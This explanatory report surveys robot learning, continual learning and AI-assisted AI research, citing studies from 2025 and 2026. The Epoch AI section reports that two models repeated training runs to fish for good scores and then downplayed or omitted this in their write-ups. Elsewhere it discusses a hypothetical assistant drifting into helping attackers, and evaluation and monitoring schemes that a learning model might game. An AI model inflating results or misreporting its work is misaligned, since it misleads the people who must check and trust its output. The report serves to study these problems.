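Robots can practice in simulation without wear on their hardware. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and movement that trained entirely in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. The simulator randomly varies properties such as friction and weight so that real conditions fall within the range the controller has trained on. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that, for Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to turn a filmed scene into a digital copy and generate thousands of trials in it. The robot also learned from 5,000 hours of touch data.

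Simulators model rigid objects better than cloth, liquids and sticky tape. Two Physical Intelligence researchers argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for real surroundings. Their company records robots at work, including their failures. When Ai and colleagues left such recordings out of the training data for the robot model π0.7, it did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

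Developers still have to repeat much of this work for each new job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which developers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use its failures to choose what to collect next. One customer got a robot to smooth the edges of metal spacers after four days of this process. That is fast for an engineering project but slower than showing a new colleague how to do the task.

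### LeCun's case against learning the world from text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued that text can't teach a model how the physical world works. In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argue that most human knowledge was never put into words. Nobody writes down that a cup moves with the table it stands on, because everyone knows it from experience.

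LeCun also compares quantities of data. A large language model of a few years ago trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying perhaps 10 bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

By this count the child has received more than 50 times as much data. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text carries more information per byte. Children born blind also learn that unsupported cups fall, so learning this does not require visual data.

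His remedy is to train models on video and have them predict features instead of pixels or words. Training on video is no longer controversial, since leading models now learn from images and video as well as text, but predicting features is disputed. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which introduced Sora, argues that making video generators larger is a promising route to general simulators of the physical world. On this view, a model that predicts video well enough has to learn physics, because physics determines what happens in the video.

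The physics tests mostly support LeCun's view. Sora's videos looked realistic but weren't physically accurate, the models trained on colliding objects copied examples instead of learning physical laws, and V-JEPA detected impossible events that pixel predictors missed. But IntPhys 2 was too hard for most models of either kind, and all these results come from models dating from 2024 and 2025.

The robotics results support his opponents. Gemini Robotics and π0.7 were built on models trained to predict text, and what those models learned from the web helps the robots follow unusual instructions, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 also had help from a model that generates pictures rather than predicting features. Figure reports that performance rises predictably with the amount of human video used in training, and Physical Intelligence has found that the ability to learn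 from such video emerges as its models grow.

The results from Helix 2.5 partly support both sides. Figure built its previous model on one that had learned from text and images, but started Helix 2.5 from random weights and trained it on human behaviour. The new model needed half as much data for each chore, and did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as the old one had in a single home it had trained in. So a robot can learn a great deal without first learning language. But the controlled experiment compared Index only against no pre-training, and a fair test of LeCun's claim would also include a model pre-trained on text.

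Index also undermines the argument from quantity. In less than eight hours, it adds as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the robot still fails at 44% of its chores. A shortage of video can't explain that. LeCun would blame the method of learning. Another possibility is that the child has also learned from how things feel when pushed, dropped and squeezed, which video of other people's hands doesn't record.

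## Learning from experience after release

The last item on the 2023 list is some ability to improve after release. A new employee at a travel office may book the wrong coach in the first week of January, but handle difficult trips from memory by June. A model whose weights stay fixed is no better in June. It may have a file of notes by then, but it has to reread them for every booking. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

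Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience without losing old ones. A developer could keep training a model on each day's work, but this can weaken the model's other abilities.

### Why new training damages old abilities

Training a neural network on new material can erase what it learned before, because the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers described this problem in small networks in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting.

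A toy model predicts train delays by adding *a* minutes if it is raining and *b* minutes if it is Friday. Both weights start at zero. The first task is rainy Fridays, when trains run 20 minutes late. Training raises both weights equally until each is 10. The second task is rainy Mondays, when trains run 15 minutes late. Only *a* counts on a Monday, so training raises *a* to 15. The model now predicts a delay of 25 minutes for rainy Fridays, although trains on those days still run 20 minutes late.

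The model can get both tasks right, with *a* = 15 and *b* = 5. But training on Mondays alone never reaches these values, because *b* has no effect on the error that training reduces.

### Replay, adapters and selective updates

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the delay model trains on Fridays and Mondays together, it reaches 15 and 5. But the more a model has learned, the more old examples it has to train on again. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that modern models go through many rounds of training, and replay would have to preserve what the model learned in each one. People who adapt somebody else's model often don't have the original data.

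Some forgetting may have a cheaper cure. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of it to tokens that rarely or never appear in the new text. When a model trains on Korean, for example, each step makes the correct Korean token more likely and every other token slightly less likely. An English token that never appears gets only downward pushes. These are tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales them. Roughly,

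$$\text{step} = \eta \, \frac{\text{average gradient}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared gradient}}}$$

where the gradient measures how strongly the error pushes on a weight and *η* is a fixed step size. A steady gradient of 0.0001 therefore moves a weight as far as a steady gradient of 1. A one-line change to the algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, and about 80% in one setting when combined with replay. It should help less when the new material uses much the same words as the old, as a month of office work in English would.

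Another approach is to freeze the old weights and add new ones. The delay model could gain a weight *c* that counts only on Mondays. Training would set it to 5 and leave Fridays alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does something similar in language models. It keeps a large table of weights *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model. Unlike *c*, the adapter affects every input while it is in place, so old abilities can still suffer. Because it is small, it also tends to learn less.

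Lin and colleagues get closer to the Monday weight. Their model has a memory layer with a million entries, and each token looks up only a few of them. Before each update, the software scores every entry *i*:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

Here *c*(*i*) is how often the new material uses the entry, |*B*| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *n*(*i*) is how many of those batches use the entry. An entry that accounts for 1% of the new lookups scores 0.046 if 9 of 1,000 ordinary batches also use it. It scores zero if all 1,000 do, because changing it could damage almost anything the model does. Training then changes only the highest-scoring entries (500 in the main experiment).

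Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with selective updates, for the same amount of new knowledge. However, the model had only 1.3 billion weights, and without the memory layer it seems to have scored only about 0.14 out of 1 before learning the facts. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory to existing models and also reports little forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged the model's reasoning on tests such as school mathematics.

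### Models that write their own training data

Training on a text can teach a model surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on short passages, then tested it on questions about them without the passages. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to just 33.5%. Their method, SEAL, has the model write better study material:

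1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of statements that follow from it.
2. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software trains the model to write more material like the set that helped most.

After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% that the model achieved with material from the much more capable GPT-4.1. The method is slow, because testing one set takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each round used 50 passages with five sets each, which would take two to three hours to test one at a time. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which ordinary work doesn't provide. When Zweiger and colleagues applied SEAL to one passage after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones.

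### Training during use

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let training continue while the model reads. After every thousand tokens or so, the software adjusts some of the weights to predict that stretch of text better:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

where *ℓ* is the prediction error on stretch *i* and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The weights thus come to hold a compressed version of the text. Earlier attempts at this worked poorly because developers had trained the starting weights to predict well as they were. Tandon and colleagues trained theirs to predict well *after* such updates. To save computation, they update only the last quarter of the model's blocks of layers. Those blocks also have a second set of weights that stays fixed, which protects old knowledge.

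With 128,000 tokens of text, the model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, and its predictions were at least as good. This makes it a faster substitute for a long context window. But it starts from the same initial weights for each new text, so it doesn't get better at a job over months.

The Nested Learning project at Google aims to make what a model learns last longer. Its model, Hope, has groups of weights that change at different speeds. The fast ones soon lose what they learned, while the slow ones change rarely and keep it longer. Behrouz and colleagues tested whether versions of Hope could learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, into English from material in context. An ordinary model coped with each language separately, but its performance collapsed when it had to learn one after the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of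 memory learned them in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's results on each language alone.

Hope's main design doesn't use ordinary attention, which makes it worse at finding a specific item in a long text. In a test that required finding one of several similar items in 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 14.8% of the time, while an ordinary model of the same kind succeeded 61.4% of the time. A version of Hope that kept attention did about as well as the ordinary model. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, says in *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, that Google's method probably just makes the model forget a little less.

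### Twenty facts in a row

In a year of work, each lesson comes on top of hundreds of others, and none of these experiments resembles that. In July, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) came slightly closer in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and wrote twenty of them one after another into a model with 4 billion weights, then tested it on the first nineteen.

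The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46% when training used 24 varied examples of each fact. A second experiment suggests that the gap has a cause other than varied examples storing a fact more firmly. The researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, and varied the method for each part separately.

| Accuracy on the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
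|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How much the model forgets depends on how it learns later facts. Varied training apparently does less damage to existing knowledge. The model can also keep traces of facts it seems to have forgotten. When it had learned a fact through repetition but could no longer answer any questions about it, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the original statement.

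Even so, the better method scored only 46% after twenty facts. Forcing successive LoRA updates to use separate parts of the model, a well-known remedy, made almost no difference. A larger model might do better, but twenty facts is fewer than a new employee learns on the first day.

### What runs in released products

Google lets business customers use LoRA to adapt Gemini, according to Transformer. The customer chooses the data and starts the training, so the model doesn't learn from its work by itself. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, comes closer by updating its Composer model from real use as often as every five hours. Each update gives all users the same new version, rather than letting one agent learn its own job.

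*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) contrasted the more ambitious methods, which were still in research, with the notes and memory features already in wide use. Forgetting is one obstacle. Another is that a model that learns each user's job needs separate weights for each user, whereas all users can share one copy of fixed weights. If everyone's feedback changed the shared copy instead, a group of malicious users could teach it to be abusive.

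### Why a skill is harder to learn than a fact

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Facts take very little experience to learn, because one sentence can contain the whole fact, a model can write 24 variations on it, and a retrieval system can store it.

A single example is not enough to teach a general skill. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a program on its tenth attempt. It has a record of all ten attempts, but the record doesn't show which of them holds the lesson or where else the lesson applies. If training uses only whether each attempt passed, it gets at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt took a day. A manager's comment such as "you forgot the refunds" provides much more information, but a person or program still has to turn it into training that helps the agent with refunds without making it look for them in tasks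 that don't involve them.

After training on repeated statements of a fact, O'Neill and colleagues' models could often state the fact but not apply it. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower when they had to answer a question properly than when they only had to mention the right fact. For example, a model asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen might reply that the metal melts below −10 °C without answering the question. Training on varied examples reduced the difference to 3 or 4 points.

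SEAL has had a small success with something closer to a skill. Given a few examples of each of eight visual puzzles, a model chose its own training settings, and 72.5% of its choices led to a right answer, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the best settings. *CLaaS* (2026) is aimed more directly at learning on the job. It trains a model on feedback about its actions in real use, and retrains it on stored experiences to limit forgetting.

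Lin and colleagues tested only the learning of facts, and they accept that retrieval already handles facts. Their larger aim is an agent that gets better at programming as it works, and it is much less clear what a retrieval system should look up for that.

### Are better notes enough?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) considers the lack of on-the-job learning a major barrier to AGI. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist has many other such tasks. He thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task they do.

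Patel also sees evidence in how AI companies spend money. They pay experts to build environments where models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets. He argues that this would be wasteful if models were about to learn such skills on the job. His argument isn't quite right, since teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it. Patel accepts this for browsers, but replies that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

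Other people think that notes and longer contexts will be enough. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects that simply scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Capacity isn't an obvious problem, since an agent that adds 2,000 tokens of permanent notes each working day would take about a year to fill half of a million-token window, and it could keep the details in files.

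The evidence for this view has become much stronger in 2026. When GPT-6 Astra had good access to its own history, it worked out the rules of nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights. On LongMemEval-V2, which tests for the knowledge an experienced colleague would have, coding agents with records of past work did far better than models without such records.

But both results mostly concern things an agent can put into words. Even with the right records, Codex did poorly on questions about local quirks, and Claude Fable 5.1 crowded its chart despite having examples of Epoch AI's style. Notes seem to convey information well but judgment much less well. The macrophage is a hard case for notes because the biologist may not be able to explain how to recognize a false one.

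A comment under Patel's essay suggests another way around the problem. A group of AI agents might need a thousand times as much experience as a person, but with 10,000 copies it could collect that experience in a tenth of the time. This could work well for consulting or programming. It doesn't help with one laboratory's slides, because a single laboratory doesn't have enough work for 10,000 copies to learn from.

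Some people expect models to learn in their weights soon. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited "some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Published results show that forgetting can be reduced, sometimes by a lot, but in small models that mostly learned facts, so they don't support these claims. Anthropic may have better unpublished results, and Amodei's weaker claim could still prove right.

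Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought human-level ability would take another five to ten years. He expected progress to be gradual, as it was with learning from examples in the context window. So far the evidence fits gradual progress better than a sudden solution. It doesn't support his specific timetable, because notes have improved faster than weight updates, and nobody knows how much of a job notes can eventually cover.

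### Testing a system that keeps changing

A major advantage of fixed weights is that evaluators can test a model before release and know that users will get the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary assistant called CodeBot to show how learning after release could undermine those tests. CodeBot refuses to write malware when tested before release. Later, some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies its users, it learns to give way when they object. After six months, it might help an attacker who makes the same claim, although nobody intended that change.

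The weights behind those refusals also serve other purposes, so catastrophic forgetting can damage the refusals just as it damaged the prediction for rainy Fridays. Training can also have stranger side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked more about goblins after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality in training.

Notes can also change an agent's behaviour, so part of this problem already exists. But someone can read a harmful note and delete it, while nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful behaviour from a model's weights.

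*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of model weights. The paper proposes a way for a compressed model to keep learning without changing the released file. The approvals would then still match the file, but they were given for the model's behaviour, which learning is meant to change.

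The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several responses:

- Set a limit on how far a model may drift from the tested version, and retest it automatically if it goes further.
- Keep detailed logs of what the model learned from use.
- Separate the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn.
- Replace one-off approval with continuous certification.

The value of a drift limit depends on how drift is measured, since a small change in the weights may cause a large change in what the model does. Separating safety behaviour from the parts that learn is attractive, and selective memory updates are a step towards it, but researchers would first have to locate that behaviour. Under continuous testing, a model that learns from everything can learn from the tests and become good at passing them. Testing would also be a huge task if each customer had a separate version. If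 10,000 versions changed daily and each test took an hour, evaluators would need to run more than 400 tests at once, around the clock.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study how a system changes, instead of testing every version. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated periods of use, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. They would switch learning off at intervals and test each copy. They could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a system in real use will change.

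Such predictions may fail for the same reason as long-range weather forecasts, because small differences can grow quickly. If the difference between two copies doubled with every session, it would grow about a millionfold in 20 sessions. A system may also have bad states that it reaches only after a rare series of events and then can't leave. No number of good simulations can prove that such states don't exist.

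Nobody knows how common these problems are in real systems, so Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend studying today's agents first, because their notes already change how they behave. They also want developers to prefer designs that are easier to predict. A system could stop accumulating experience once forecasts of its behavior become unreliable, or return to an earlier version when a monitor raises an alarm. Returning to an earlier version would discard anything useful the system had learned since, which gives its owner a reason to ignore the alarm.

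## AI systems that help build better AI systems

A model with fixed weights can't learn a job by doing it, but it can help build a better AI system. People make these systems largely from code and data, and models can produce both.

"Self-improvement" can mean several things. An agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools or code while the model inside it stays the same. A model can also help people train its successor, for instance by writing training code and running experiments. In a full loop, which nobody has demonstrated, each model would decide what to try and build the next model without people.

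"Recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. In the broad sense, it is any process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Some of the public argument about whether recursive self-improvement has begun is about which meaning to use.

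### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program. It starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

1. The software picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent's model examines a task that the agent failed and proposes a change to the agent's code, such as a better tool for editing files.
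3. The agent makes the change, and the software runs the new version on a set of programming problems.
4. If the new version still works, it joins the archive with its score.

The archive also keeps weaker versions, because a change that doesn't help at first can make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench test problems, up from 20%. The model's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from better scaffolding. The model's own abilities therefore limit how much the method can improve the agent.

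Choosing agents by score also rewards luck. Suppose 80 versions of an agent are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems. The highest scorer will get about 62% on average. Developers can detect this by retesting it on new problems.

The same loop can improve a model that the agent is training, instead of the agent itself. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps changes that lower the model's prediction error. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* also uses the scores to train the agent's own model, so that it learns to propose better changes.

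According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the changes that worked in autoresearch were things like adjusting the training algorithm's settings and, in some cases, changing the random seed. Karpathy considered the adjustments real but not ground-breaking. A new seed only changes the random numbers that training uses, so any improvement from it is luck.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about AI that helps people train a successor comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. It examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The evidence included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length.

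The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

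METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If this means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The investigators are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits METR's explanation, but many other things changed at Anthropic in the same period.

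METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the strongest evidence is presumably not public. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable motive, but the redactions prevent readers from checking much of METR's argument.

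Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate for agents, reads the public graph differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for this, he estimates an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but thinks the newer internal models rule this out. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the test scores. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the redacted evidence.

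METR gives other reasons its figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of other companies, which could mean Anthropic was partly catching up.

The exact number matters because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that it has crossed the threshold.

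### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and does not measure how much sooner the results arrived.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, according to its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an account on a Russian technology site, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of changes that the company handed entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

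Google DeepMind also tracks its models' progress with an index built from 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, which matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with no acceleration. Google DeepMind attributes Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

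In the same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement because Gemini models were helping to create the next Gemini. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. These remarks are compatible with the October report if both men meant the term broadly, since a model can help with most of the code without measurably speeding up the whole project. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind.

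OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use agents. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day in August and $2,400 by October. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

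Agents worked under human direction. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

### Why a twelvefold gain can shrink to a twofold one

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, their estimate was half that. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

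Even if every answer were accurate, the company wouldn't move 12 times as fast. Suppose a share *f* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. A job that took 100 days would take about 54, with 50 days for the half that AI doesn't speed up and about four for the other half. These figures are illustrative and aren't an estimate for any company, since nobody has published a reliable value of *f*.

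| Share of the work that goes 12 times faster | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times |
| 100% | 12 times |

Making AI faster at work it already does adds little to overall speed. If AI speeds up half of the work, increasing that speedup from 12 times to 24 raises the overall speedup only from 1.85 times to 1.92, while extending the twelvefold speedup to three-quarters of the work raises it to 3.2. By the same formula, if the 26% of Anthropic's work that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the company would have moved 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would therefore have to come largely from AI's help with work that people lead, which is how Anthropic's staff described it to METR.

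Finding *f* requires a list of the tasks that make up AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI classified its agents' work using the list's six broad phases, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Between January and August, the agents did more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of their output.

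The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when code becomes easier to produce, they write more of it and test more ideas. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used this increase to estimate the gain in a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026).

Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would then be impossible, so either the other work limits researchers less than assumed, or much of the new code is less useful than the old. Kwa assumes that the quality of the code hasn't changed, and all his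 models then put the gain above 2. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

Other surveys also produce smaller numbers when respondents estimate value rather than speed. In one by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If output were proportional to team size, the agents would have to multiply the remaining 60%'s output by about 1.7 to make up for the loss. These answers are still opinions, but researchers may have considered the loss of colleagues more carefully than they would a Slack poll.

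### Tests of AI as a researcher

If a full loop is close, agents should be able to take a research project from the first idea to a working result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a human-made method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

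Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and for the same running time it achieved 15%. The method also seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, achieving only 2% of SDPO's gain by Epoch's measure.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. For a company that wants to automate research, this may be worse than the low scores, because a person has to check every result.

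The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, so neither had to come up with the method. Astra scored highest with a partial copy of SDPO, and Fable 5.1 abandoned an attempt to rebuild it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

The comparison is a little unfair because SDPO is a method that worked, and most research ideas don't. A good human researcher with the same budget and one attempt might also have produced nothing useful. Epoch also tested only one innovation, and Owen and Bye point out that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have. These caveats do less to excuse the misleading write-ups.

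Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which criticizes most tests of automated research for covering narrow tasks with easily verified results, where agents do best.

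AI agents made only small gains in METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun contest. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

### When the loop would speed itself up

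A company that goes twice as fast because of AI, and stays at that speed, has a faster research department but no runaway loop. For the loop to speed itself up, each better model has to raise the speed of research by more than the next improvement raises the amount of work. If research speed grows by a factor *g* with each step and the work needed for a step grows by a factor *w*, then

$$\frac{\text{time for next step}}{\text{time for this step}} = \frac{w}{g}$$

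Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster and each step takes 20% more work than the last. Each step then takes about 92% as long as the one before, and after ten steps progress is more than twice as fast. If each model instead makes research 20% faster and each step takes 30% more work, AI still helps at every step, but after ten steps each one takes more than twice as long as at the start.

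*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* adds that *g* is unlikely to stay constant, because AI's contribution to each kind of research work follows an S-shaped curve. AI is no use at first, then quickly takes over much of the work, and then has little left to add. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration could come from the steep part of the curve for coding, and it would fade unless AI also became good at another large part of research work.

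A shortage of computing power could slow the loop, because faster coders think of more experiments than a company has chips to run. In August, OpenAI's new security rules cut the computing power for certain training work on its Astra models by 59%. Within a week, other models were using about 85% of the freed computing power, as one would expect if researchers always have more experiments waiting. But METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, for training or for experiments, would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months.

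Experiments also take time. If an idea takes two weeks to program and six weeks to train at full scale, instant programming shortens the cycle only from eight weeks to six. Companies can run several experiments at once, which needs more chips, or make each run faster. In the speedrun, volunteers cut a small model's training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over roughly two years, on standardised hardware.

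Getting there took 82 separate improvements, and the human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. As the easy ideas run out, *w* rises. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI has already automated a major component of AI research, but in a reply to a reader he concedes that there is little evidence yet of AI producing insights that change a whole field. That concession was weakened when Levent Alpöge and Claude produced their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, months after the essay appeared in May. However, new ways of training models are harder to verify than proofs, because they have to be tested in expensive experiments.

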